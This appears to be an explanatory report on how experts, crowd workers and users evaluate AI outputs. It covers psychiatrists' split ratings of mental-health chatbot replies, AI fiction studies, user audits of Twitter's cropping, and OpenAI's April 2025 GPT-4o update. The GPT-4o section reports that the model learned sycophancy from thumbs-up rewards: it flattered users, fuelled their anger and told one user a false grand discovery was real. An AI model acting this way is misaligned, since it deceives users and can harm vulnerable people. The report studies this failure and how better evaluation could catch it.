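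Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. This one does no obvious harm and directs the user to help, so A would probably score it well. B thought a safe reply could be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again, and would mark this one down for its coldness. C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances, and might object that the reply assumes he can get to a doctor.

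They also disagreed about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. A gave 170 replies a 4 on this factor, and C gave 163 of them a 2.

Jafari and colleagues call A's outlook "safety-first", but B gave the lowest scores on both harm factors and so apparently saw the most danger. On the published scale, a 5 means no harm. C gave the highest scores, so unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the replies safer than A and B did, and also less adequate. The researchers instead interpret C's high scores as a sign that C found the replies especially harmful. A developer who chose A from the interviews as a strict safety reviewer would have been better off with B.

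### What an average would mean

Suppose psychiatrists A and B each give a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2. The average is 3.3, close to a 3, which on this scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is slightly too directive. None of the psychiatrists thinks that. A and B consider the chatbot's role clear enough, and C sees no disclaimer.

A developer who trains a model on the 3.3 average learns only that the reply was mediocre, and might make it less directive, which nobody asked for. If the developer knew C's reason, they could add a sentence saying that the user is talking to an AI, which might satisfy C without bothering A. The majority score of 4 would at least reflect a view that somebody holds, but C would be outvoted nearly every time.

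Averaging works well when experts share a standard and make occasional mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. When experts hold different standards, averaging only blends them. As Jafari put it in Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all." By the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average, about 32 psychiatrists would raise the figure for boundaries to 0.75, which the same guideline calls excellent. Another 32 psychiatrists would then produce nearly the same average, but it would still be a compromise between two rules about disclaimers.

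The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from principle and how much from mistakes, because no psychiatrist scored the same reply twice. Each outlook also had only one representative, so C's low scores may partly reflect a personal habit of scoring harshly. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can usually find a principle to justify what they have already done. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States.

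The split may extend beyond these three. When the researchers presented their findings at a psychiatric conference, they polled more than 100 psychiatrists in the audience, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. Stanford University gives no figures for the poll, and people who had just heard a talk about disagreement may not have been typical.

### Whether more training would help

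Jafari and colleagues doubt that a longer training session would have solved the problem. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, and that if further discussion had brought their scores together, the three might only have been conforming to one another.

However, the wording of the scale probably caused some of the disagreement. For boundaries, a 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 describes one that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply with no disclaimer that makes no diagnosis and recommends a doctor fits half of each description, so A and C could both claim to be following the text. If the form had asked separately whether the reply said it came from an AI and whether it recommended a doctor, A and C would probably have given the same answers and disagreed only about how much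 a missing disclaimer matters.

Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used a form of this kind and found much better agreement. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations in which the user might be suicidal, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had pointed the user to a 24-hour crisis service. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 75% of the judgements.

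The form already classed a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, which settled the dispute between A and C. The clinicians only had to check whether the disclosure was there. Somebody still had to decide how serious each omission was, and the high agreement doesn't show that the decision was right.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test. They trained for the task and received feedback between batches of conversations. Bentley acknowledges that a shared workplace culture may have raised their agreement. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. Under the form's rules, a single serious omission determines the whole rating, so a clinician who notices a missing crisis number can give the opposite rating from a colleague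 who overlooks it.

Other researchers have given clinicians far longer than 90 minutes to work out a common standard. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed 22 safety criteria for chatbots that talk to teenagers and refined them over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring with clinicians. They applied the criteria to whole simulated conversations. When a simulated teenager pushed back after the chatbot had set a limit, failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The three psychiatrists saw only single replies, so they could not have noticed a chatbot giving in. They also had to imagine who had written each message, and B pointed out that each of them might imagine a different person.

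### Users and therapists on the same answers

Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and people who support others through a crisis may have their own standards. Researchers don't often ask them. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026), a review of 135 papers, found that mental health professionals had little part in evaluations and that many studies relied on general measures that miss users' experience.

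Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, had 23 licensed therapists and 150 lay people from the crowd-work site Prolific rate the same set of answers. The set covered 90 questions posted on a counselling website, each with one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers didn't tell the raters beforehand that AI might have written some of the answers.

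Both groups rated the AI answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful than the therapists' answers. Even so, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed help. The therapists were reluctant to recommend chatbots for anything beyond general information, often because they feared incorrect or harmful advice.

Similar average ratings don't show that lay raters can stand in for therapists, because the two groups may object to different answers. Each person rated the answers to three questions, so the 23 therapists made only 69 comparisons and left at least 21 of the 90 questions unrated. The researchers had also checked every answer for harmful content before the survey, so the study can't show whether lay raters would notice dangerous advice or whether therapists would agree with their objections.

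### Trained listeners and crowd workers

Some people have relevant training without being clinicians. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Experts and Novices for AI Data Work*, recruited 11 experienced volunteers from 7 Cups, a website where people in distress can chat with trained listeners. They compared these listeners with 15 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no counselling experience, and paid everyone $20 an hour.

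The chatbot in this study plays a person seeking help, so that new volunteers can practise on it. Its character, Andrew, is a 22-year-old whose girlfriend left him two weeks ago. Each participant chatted with Andrew for up to ten minutes and then went back through the conversation line by line. They corrected the labels the software had given their own messages, such as "empathy" or "open question", and could invent new ones. If one of Andrew's replies didn't make sense, they chose a better one from a list or wrote their own.

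| Average number per person | Listeners | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels corrected | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| New labels invented | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Replies replaced from the list | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| New replies written | 10.4 | 8.9 |

The differences in the two middle rows were statistically significant. Crowd workers were good enough at simple labelling. Adding their labelled messages to the training data raised the software's accuracy score from 0.517 to 0.589 (1 would be perfect), while the listeners' messages raised it to 0.576. This comparison somewhat favours the crowd workers, whose messages were shorter and probably easier to label. Of the 15 new labels the crowd workers invented, 11 were close to existing ones.

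The listeners wrote better lines for Andrew. Their new replies revealed his feelings about twice as often and added more to his story, but were not significantly more coherent. Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that independent experts rated the quality of the work, but in their methods section they describe members of the research team doing it.

The third row of the table matters most for finding faults in AI outputs. Listeners replaced about twice as many of Andrew's replies as crowd workers did, which suggests that training helps with exploration as well as verification. However, the study didn't establish how many of the replaced replies were wrong. The conversations also differed, with listeners asking more open questions and crowd workers giving more advice, so Andrew may have responded badly to different things in each group. If so, a project that used only listeners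 would miss the replies that go wrong when an untrained person talks to the chatbot.

The listeners found the tasks easier than the crowd workers did but enjoyed them less, and described the work as tedious and repetitive. They had mostly joined to help the 7 Cups community rather than for the money. Some of them, however, found inventing new labels interesting because it made them think.

Checking lay raters' flags could be just as tedious, especially if most are wrong. The teaching experts in the university chatbot project also found scoring tedious. Sun and colleagues suggest asking experts only about the parts of a conversation that went badly and showing them what their work achieves, but tested neither idea.

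### Which expert checks an objection

The psychiatrists' scores show how much can depend on which expert reviews an objection. Suppose lay raters object to the boundaries in 100 of the 360 replies, chosen at random, and an expert upholds an objection if she scores the reply 2 or lower. C would uphold about 92. A, who never scored a reply below 3 on this factor, would uphold none. The project would record a false-alarm rate of about 8% with C and 100% with A, even though the lay raters had done the same work. If A's verdicts then went back to the lay raters as feedback, they would learn to stop mentioning disclaimers.

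One solution is to send every objection to several experts. In the earlier example, one expert's time cost about $1,040 per valid objection, and three experts would cost $3,125. The project would also need a rule for combining their verdicts. If one yes were enough, C would pass nearly everything, while a majority rule would usually overrule C.

It would be cheaper to decide on each kind of objection once. The objection "It didn't say it was an AI", for example, could apply to hundreds of replies. A few experts with different outlooks and people who use such services could decide when a chatbot must say so, and turn the decision into an evaluation criterion. Crowd workers could then check whether each reply meets it. An LLM judge could do some of this work too, but it would need supervision. With Bentley's form, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' majority verdicts well (alpha 0.81), but the four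 models tested missed 15% to 23% of the judgements that the majority had called highly harmful. The experts would spend their time on the disputed questions, which they may also find less tedious than checking flags one by one.

Some objections will fit no existing criterion, and an expert will have to judge them individually. She should record her reason and whether she thinks the objector is wrong about the facts or is right about them but worried about something unimportant. A second expert could review rejections made because the worry seemed unimportant, since an expert with a different outlook is most likely to reverse those. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they begin and that developers keep the scores from each outlook separate. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits it. Choosing which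 experts to favor is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, because its next user may be in danger or merely curious.

Jafari and colleagues also suggest that strong disagreement should lead to human review or make the chatbot more cautious. Review helps only if the reviewer has the authority to choose between the standards. Otherwise it just adds a fourth opinion. Making the chatbot more cautious also favors some standards over others, because answering every disputed message with a disclaimer and a phone number may satisfy A and C but produce the cold reply that B fears. If the developer has recorded B's dissent and later finds that people close the chat when they see the disclaimer, it will know which decisions to reopen.

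## The 2025 GPT-4o update and AI-written fiction: when user ratings and expert opinion conflict

Recording an expert's dissent before a release helps only if somebody has to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI had a new version of ChatGPT that users rated well but some of its own testers distrusted. The company had to choose between the two kinds of evidence. It released the version and began withdrawing it three days later. The two studies discussed below only compare lay raters with better-trained ones and don't combine them in a workflow.

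### How the update passed its tests

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trained its updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

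OpenAI checked each new version in four ways. It ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and separate safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. It ran an A/B test, giving the version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it behaved, which they called a "vibe check". These testers were experts in designing models, not psychiatrists or other outside professionals. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave that already discouraged sycophancy.

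The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, and the test also used thumbs-up rates as one of its measures. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on that measure.

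OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not mention the testers' misgivings. It disclosed them in a second account on 2 May and announced changes to the release process. OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish the known limitations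 of each update.

### What reporters found later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had compared several versions of the update in the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

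OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the testers had identified the problem but nobody brought it into the formal review because the process had no place to record it.

Withdrawing the update also fixed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. An A/B test only measures which version users prefer, so it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

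The April update therefore can't explain all the harm that reporters have since linked to ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. His parents sued OpenAI, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the case would bring the subject before a jury. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users coming back, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

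OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should, as PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending") reported.

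### Who could have stopped the release

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but its account describes no rule for cases where testers had doubts and the test results were good. The company therefore had to decide while under pressure to ship. The software developer Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' informal "vibe checks".

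Giving every tester a veto would cause other problems. People often dislike a change because it is new, and nobody can check the claim that a model feels slightly off. A more workable rule would let any tester's objection trigger a check before release, and base the release decision on what the check finds. This applies the one-yes rule to releases, with the check as the verification step.

For this to work, the tester has to say what is wrong. Suppose she writes that the model praises ideas regardless of their merit. A colleague could then give 50 sensible and 50 hopeless business plans to both the old version and the new one. If the old version praises five of the hopeless plans and the new one praises 30, she is right and the release should wait. If both praise 30, the new version is no worse, but the company has found a fault in the product it is already selling. (After the real release,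 one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.)

Such a check might take a day. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a day's delay for each would have added only five days in total. Developers can also measure sycophancy in real conversations. Willison quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, which used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. The study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, so the average alone would not have shown where the problem was worst.

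OpenAI's promise to block releases based on qualitative evidence addresses part of the problem. But in its May 2025 account, OpenAI doesn't say how many testers must object, how specific their objections must be, or who decides if testers disagree. Without such rules, a manager who wants to launch can still decide that a concern is too vague to count.

### An earlier warning about crowd ratings

Researchers had already shown that people can favor the wrong answers. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, and others had factual errors or poor English. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and half about 50. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared two versions at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie.

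The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Every version started at 1,000 points and gained or lost points with each comparison. The bigger the gap between two versions' ratings, the more often the higher-rated one should win.

When the workers judged accuracy alone, correct short answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. With an eight-point gap, the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The errors were obvious, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

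A second group, whom Wu and Aji call experts, rated the same two kinds of answer 1,040 and 787, which implies that the correct one would win about 81% of the time. But length also swayed this group. For overall quality, they rated long answers with one minor error at 1,137 and correct short answers at 1,029, which may be reasonable if the extra detail is useful and the error is trivial. The crowd workers rated even long answers with several major errors above correct short ones (1,025 versus 970).

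The "experts" were 20 people who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special training in the subjects of the questions. They judged a sample of 200 comparisons, while the crowd judged 5,280. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect the experts' more careful reading as much as their knowledge.

Wu and Aji titled one section of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Their results support this advice for accuracy ratings, but not for every job a crowd could do. The workers only had to choose between answers. A worker asked to mark any advice that could hurt a reader might well have flagged the ten cups of coffee.

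### Trained writers and lay readers on AI fiction

The quality of a paragraph of fiction is harder to judge than whether ten cups of coffee are good for stress, because a researcher can't look it up. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how trained and lay readers judge fiction. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

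The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of each author's work and a description of what the passage should contain. The researchers paired 150 human passages with 150 from the models.

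In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the original passages that the writers and models had to imitate out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired with three written by humans.

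The 28 writers were also the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 crowd workers with college degrees. Readers were not told which passages came from AI. For each pair, they chose the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything higher favours AI. These ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the AI passage 70% of the time, the odds are 70 to 30 (2.33) for the AI passage and 30 to 70 (0.43) for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4, although readers pick the AI passage only a little more than twice as often. The table gives each odds ratio and the share of choices for AI that it implies.

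| Question and model | Trained readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, before fine-tuning | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style, before | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Closer to the author's style, after | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Before fine-tuning, the trained readers clearly preferred the writing in the human passages, while the lay readers leaned towards the AI ones. Fine-tuning moved both groups towards AI, by about 31 percentage points on quality for the trained readers and 13 for the lay readers. Afterwards, the lay readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than the trained readers did.

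The figures from before and after fine-tuning are not fully comparable, because the first set covers 50 authors and three models and the second covers 30 authors and one model. The second set also has only 30 passages, all short, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model could sustain a novel. All the models date from 2024, so the results before fine-tuning probably understate what current models can do.

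The lay readers agreed very little with one another. On quality, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained readers. The lay readers' 57% therefore reflects a slight overall lean towards AI among people who differed widely over particular passages.

### Quality or the signs of machine writing

The trained readers may have rejected the first set of AI passages because they were badly written, or because they recognised and disliked an AI style. Chakrabarty and colleagues investigated this with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the AI passages written before fine-tuning and 3% of those written after.

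Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high Pangram detection score. On style, going from the lowest score to the highest cut the odds of being chosen by a factor of 6.3. Pangram flagged nearly all the AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score almost entirely reflects whether AI or a human wrote the passage. The finding therefore adds little to the main result, an odds ratio of 0.16, which already implies a factor of about 6.3.

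The frequency of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, and three features of style together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, these features explained almost none of the link. A cliché is a fault whoever writes it, so some of the experts' dislike was probably a judgement of quality. The remaining three quarters of the link before fine-tuning could come from other weaknesses the researchers didn't measure, or from readers who suspected that a machine wrote the text.

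Once fine-tuning had hidden the signs of AI writing, the trained readers chose the AI passages 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. This also suggests that they weren't only judging whether a passage was written by AI. If they had been, they should have had no preference once the signs were hidden, so they must have liked something about the AI passages.

In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the same writers and 131 lay readers gave for their judgements. The lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The writers gave longer explanations and more often quoted particular lines, and two writers working separately sometimes named the same flaw or image. That suggests the writers were responding to the text and not just guessing at its origin.

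But the writers' standards were less settled than their explanations suggest. The researchers later interviewed 21 of them and revealed which of the passages they had chosen were written by AI. One writer admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", much like the lay readers. Another was horrified that they couldn't tell the difference. Some began to question their criteria or to value the effort behind human writing more. These views are defensible, but a writer who adopts them after learning who wrote a passage is no longer judging only the text.

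Researchers could separate the explanations further by having an editor remove the clichés from AI passages and add similar ones to human passages. They could also ask readers, after choosing, to guess who wrote each passage. If trained readers still marked down the cleaned-up passages they took for AI, recognizing AI authorship would explain much of their preference.

### What a preference leaves out

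An average of lay preferences measures how much a particular group of people prefers one output to another at the moment they choose. Sometimes that is what a developer needs to know. A publisher who wants to predict sales has good reason to care about the lay readers' choices, even if the trained writers disagree with them. The trained writers' view is also only a preference, and no later event showed that they were right about the fiction.

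When a chatbot gives personal advice, how much users like an answer is a poor measure of its quality. Users may enjoy an answer that harms them a month later, and they can't mark down an error they don't notice. Average ratings also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if all seven switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

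Unlike a preference, an objection includes a reason that someone else can check. One lay reader in the fiction study complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". This is a fair objection to the passage's readability but a mistaken one to its style, since Wallace was known for very long sentences. An expert can make this distinction only because the reader explained the problem, whereas a vote against the passage would have counted the same in both cases.

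ChatGPT's users gave favourable numbers in the A/B test, but some objected in writing after the release. One complained of "absurd, unearned praise" on OpenAI's forum, in a discussion titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. This was the testers' misgiving, stated more precisely. OpenAI might have heard it earlier if the A/B test had asked people what bothered them about an answer and staff had read the replies, including complaints that only one person made.

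The number of complaints about the flattery would not show how many users minded it, because annoyed people are more likely to write. Staff should check what the complaints describe before deciding how much the number matters. Asking for objections would also miss some of the people at risk. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. He had no reason to complain while he believed it, so a tester or someone close to him would have had to object instead.

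## User audits: ordinary people report AI failures and practitioners check them

ChatGPT's users described its flattery on a public forum without anyone asking them to look for it. People have found faults in many other systems this way, by running into them in daily life and then testing whether they were real. Researchers call this user auditing. Users explore the system, and practitioners, the staff who build and test it, verify what the users find. Practitioners know the software well but may know little about the lives of the people it affects.

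Most of the evidence comes from case studies of finished disputes. Two systems described below, WeAudit and HAAC, combine users and practitioners in one workflow, but neither has been compared with practitioners working alone.

### Faults that people meet in daily use

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people noticed or investigated harmful behaviour while using a system normally. "Everyday" describes the use rather than the users' skill, and several of the users were researchers. One was Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, who searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record.

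Users can find failures that a company's own tests miss, because users encounter situations the testers didn't think of. In one case that Shen and colleagues cite, a team spent months removing racial and gender biases from software that writes captions for images. After the release, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that anyone who uploaded a picture of their own mosque would have noticed.

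Some of these faults are easy to confirm. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", one screenshot was enough, because the software should never do that to anyone. Sweeney's advertisement was not enough by itself to show that Google treated Black people differently, so she had to search for many names and compare the results. Shen and colleagues call the first kind of check an instance-based audit and the second a comparison-based audit. Users can often complete an instance-based audit themselves, but a comparison-based audit needs a large and careful test.

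### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to decide which part of a photo to show in its preview. The model, trained on records of where people look in pictures, scored each region of the photo, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. If a photo showed two people far apart, a tiny difference in score could decide which of them appeared.

In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. It still showed only him after he flipped the image. Other people joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still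 showed McConnell.

Twitter replied that its earlier testing had not found "evidence of racial or gender bias" but that it had more analysis to do, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company admitted it should have published its test method when it introduced the system.

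Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test for *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined random pairs of celebrity portraits side by side, 10,000 times for each pair of groups, and recorded which person the model scored higher. The table combines their results with the summary in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter reported the first two results as differences of 4% and 8% from an even split.

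| What users claimed | What Twitter found |
|---|---|
| The crop favours white people over Black people | It chose the white person about 54% of the time |
| The crop favours men over women | It chose the woman about 58% of the time |
| The crop shows women's bodies and not their heads | About three crops in 100 missed the head, for women and men alike |
| People can't choose how their own photo appears | Twitter agreed |

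The model chose the white person about 57% of the time among women and 52% among men. The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the model chose the white woman 63.5% of the time.

The users were therefore right about race, but their posts could not have shown how large the bias was. A model that chooses the white person 54% of the time still chooses the Black person in 46 pairs out of 100, so anyone could have found a counterexample within a few tries. Detecting a bias of that size reliably takes about 1,200 pairs. The picture of McConnell and Obama showed that the model chose one photo over another, and it spread because the result was striking.

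One user ran a more systematic experiment with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the model favoured the Black faces. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast explains the difference, because most of the celebrity portraits had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. They haven't proved this, but the result clearly depended on the set-up, since the model favoured Black men over white men when they scored each portrait separately before comparing the scores. A test done in good faith before the launch could easily have missed the bias or found the opposite one. The posts were valuable mainly because they made Twitter test again.

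### A complaint that the first check missed

The complaint about how images of women's bodies were cropped seemed to be a false alarm. Yee and colleagues examined 100 tall images of men and 100 of women. When a crop missed the head, it usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt.

*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane) started instead from pictures that users had complained about. Many were full-length photos of women at award ceremonies, in front of walls covered with company logos. The researchers collected 336 photos of this kind and ran them through Twitter's model. In 138 of them (41%), the crop cut off or sidelined the woman's face and focused on her body. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across the seven photo albums. Apple's model produced no such crops, and Google's failed to include the whole face in only three photos.

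Both studies can be right, because Twitter estimated how often the problem occurred in a broad sample, while Prabhu and colleagues estimated how often it occurred in the conditions users had described. A practitioner who checks a complaint on a random sample may miss the problem because too few of the inputs resemble the user's. She should first try to reproduce it with the kind of input the user had, and then find out how common that input is.

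The users' explanation was probably wrong, however. Some had suspected that the model had learned a "male gaze" from the people whose eye movements it copied. Prabhu and colleagues found that the model mostly focused on logos and accessories that happened to be near the body. They tested only photos of women, so their study doesn't show whether the model crops men in front of the same walls any better. But a woman whose preview shows her chest and not her face has the same reason to object whatever the cause. Practitioners should record what a user observed separately from why the user thinks it happened, so that they don't dismiss the observation if the explanation proves wrong.

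Without waiting to settle these questions, Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on its cropping model, and by May 2021 it was showing photos of standard shapes in full. Yee and colleagues argued that equal cropping rates would not have been enough, because the meaning of cropping someone out depends on the picture. Leaving a Black engineer out of a team photo is different from leaving him out of a photo of suspects. Showing the whole photo answered all four complaints, including the ones Twitter had not confirmed, so practitioners can spend less time deciding who was right when a fix is this easy.

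### Publicity and proof

In January 2019, a Twitter user complained that a preview of two men and two women had cut off both women's heads. Few people joined in, and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues can't fully explain why the complaint about race attracted thousands of people 20 months later, but they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made users more alert to racial bias.

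Two disputes about online reviews show that publicity depends little on proof. Small business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum, and almost 700 lawsuits followed, but all were unsuccessful and nobody ever proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form, but the site gave guests no way to talk to one another, and the discovery drew little attention. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

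Shen and colleagues suggest letting users vote for the reports that most deserve attention. Voting would help practitioners prioritize a long list, but it would also have ranked reports about Yelp far above those about Booking.com. Votes indicate how many people care about a fault more reliably than they indicate whether the fault exists.

Later evidence clearly supported the users in two of the four disputes that Shen and colleagues studied in depth, the ones about race on Twitter and the Booking.com scores. This is not an estimate of how often users are right, because the researchers found their cases through the news, social media and their own knowledge, and would have missed most complaints that drew little attention.

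Duplicate reports add little work. One person can check the Booking.com minimum in a few minutes, however many guests report it, so the work of checking rare objections depends on the number of distinct claims, not the number of messages. The proposal *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports let people discover harm, but that somebody must combine them before anyone can act on them. Combining them can also reveal faults that appear only when cases are compared. For example, 300 refusals of people with similar surnames are a reason to test a chatbot that screens tenants, even though a single refusal proves nothing. The reports can't replace that test, because satisfied applicants don't write in and nobody knows how many there were.

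### Twenty labels and a toxicity filter

Most users don't have the time or skill to test thousands of inputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool built to do much of this work for them. The researchers tried it on Perspective API, which news sites and others use to score how toxic comments are, so that they can hide toxic ones or send them to a moderator.

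The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool then uses collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, to predict how she would rate a much larger set. Perspective's training data includes individual people's ratings of each comment, so the tool can fill in her missing ratings using those of people who resemble her. Training takes about 30 seconds.

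She then picks a topic, such as a group of insults, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ones. She reads the examples, selects those that support her case and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The tool treats her opinion as the standard and looks for where Perspective departs from it, whereas most evaluations would do the reverse.

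Seventeen people without technical training found problems that experts' audits had already identified, as well as others that had received little attention. Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate, which stigmatises a group without obvious insults, and too harsh on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed for their own use. An outsider could easily read a reclaimed slur as an attack, so experience helps people to recognise the second fault.

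The study is good evidence that lay people can widen the search for failures, but with only 17 volunteers it can't establish how often they would, or how many of their reports a developer would accept. The tool's predictions may also be least reliable for people with the most unusual views, because the training data may include nobody who rated comments as they do. They can correct the tool by rating more comments, and they still read the examples before reporting them, but they may never see the comments on which it wrongly predicted that they would agree with Perspective.

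### From a user's concern to a practitioner's desk

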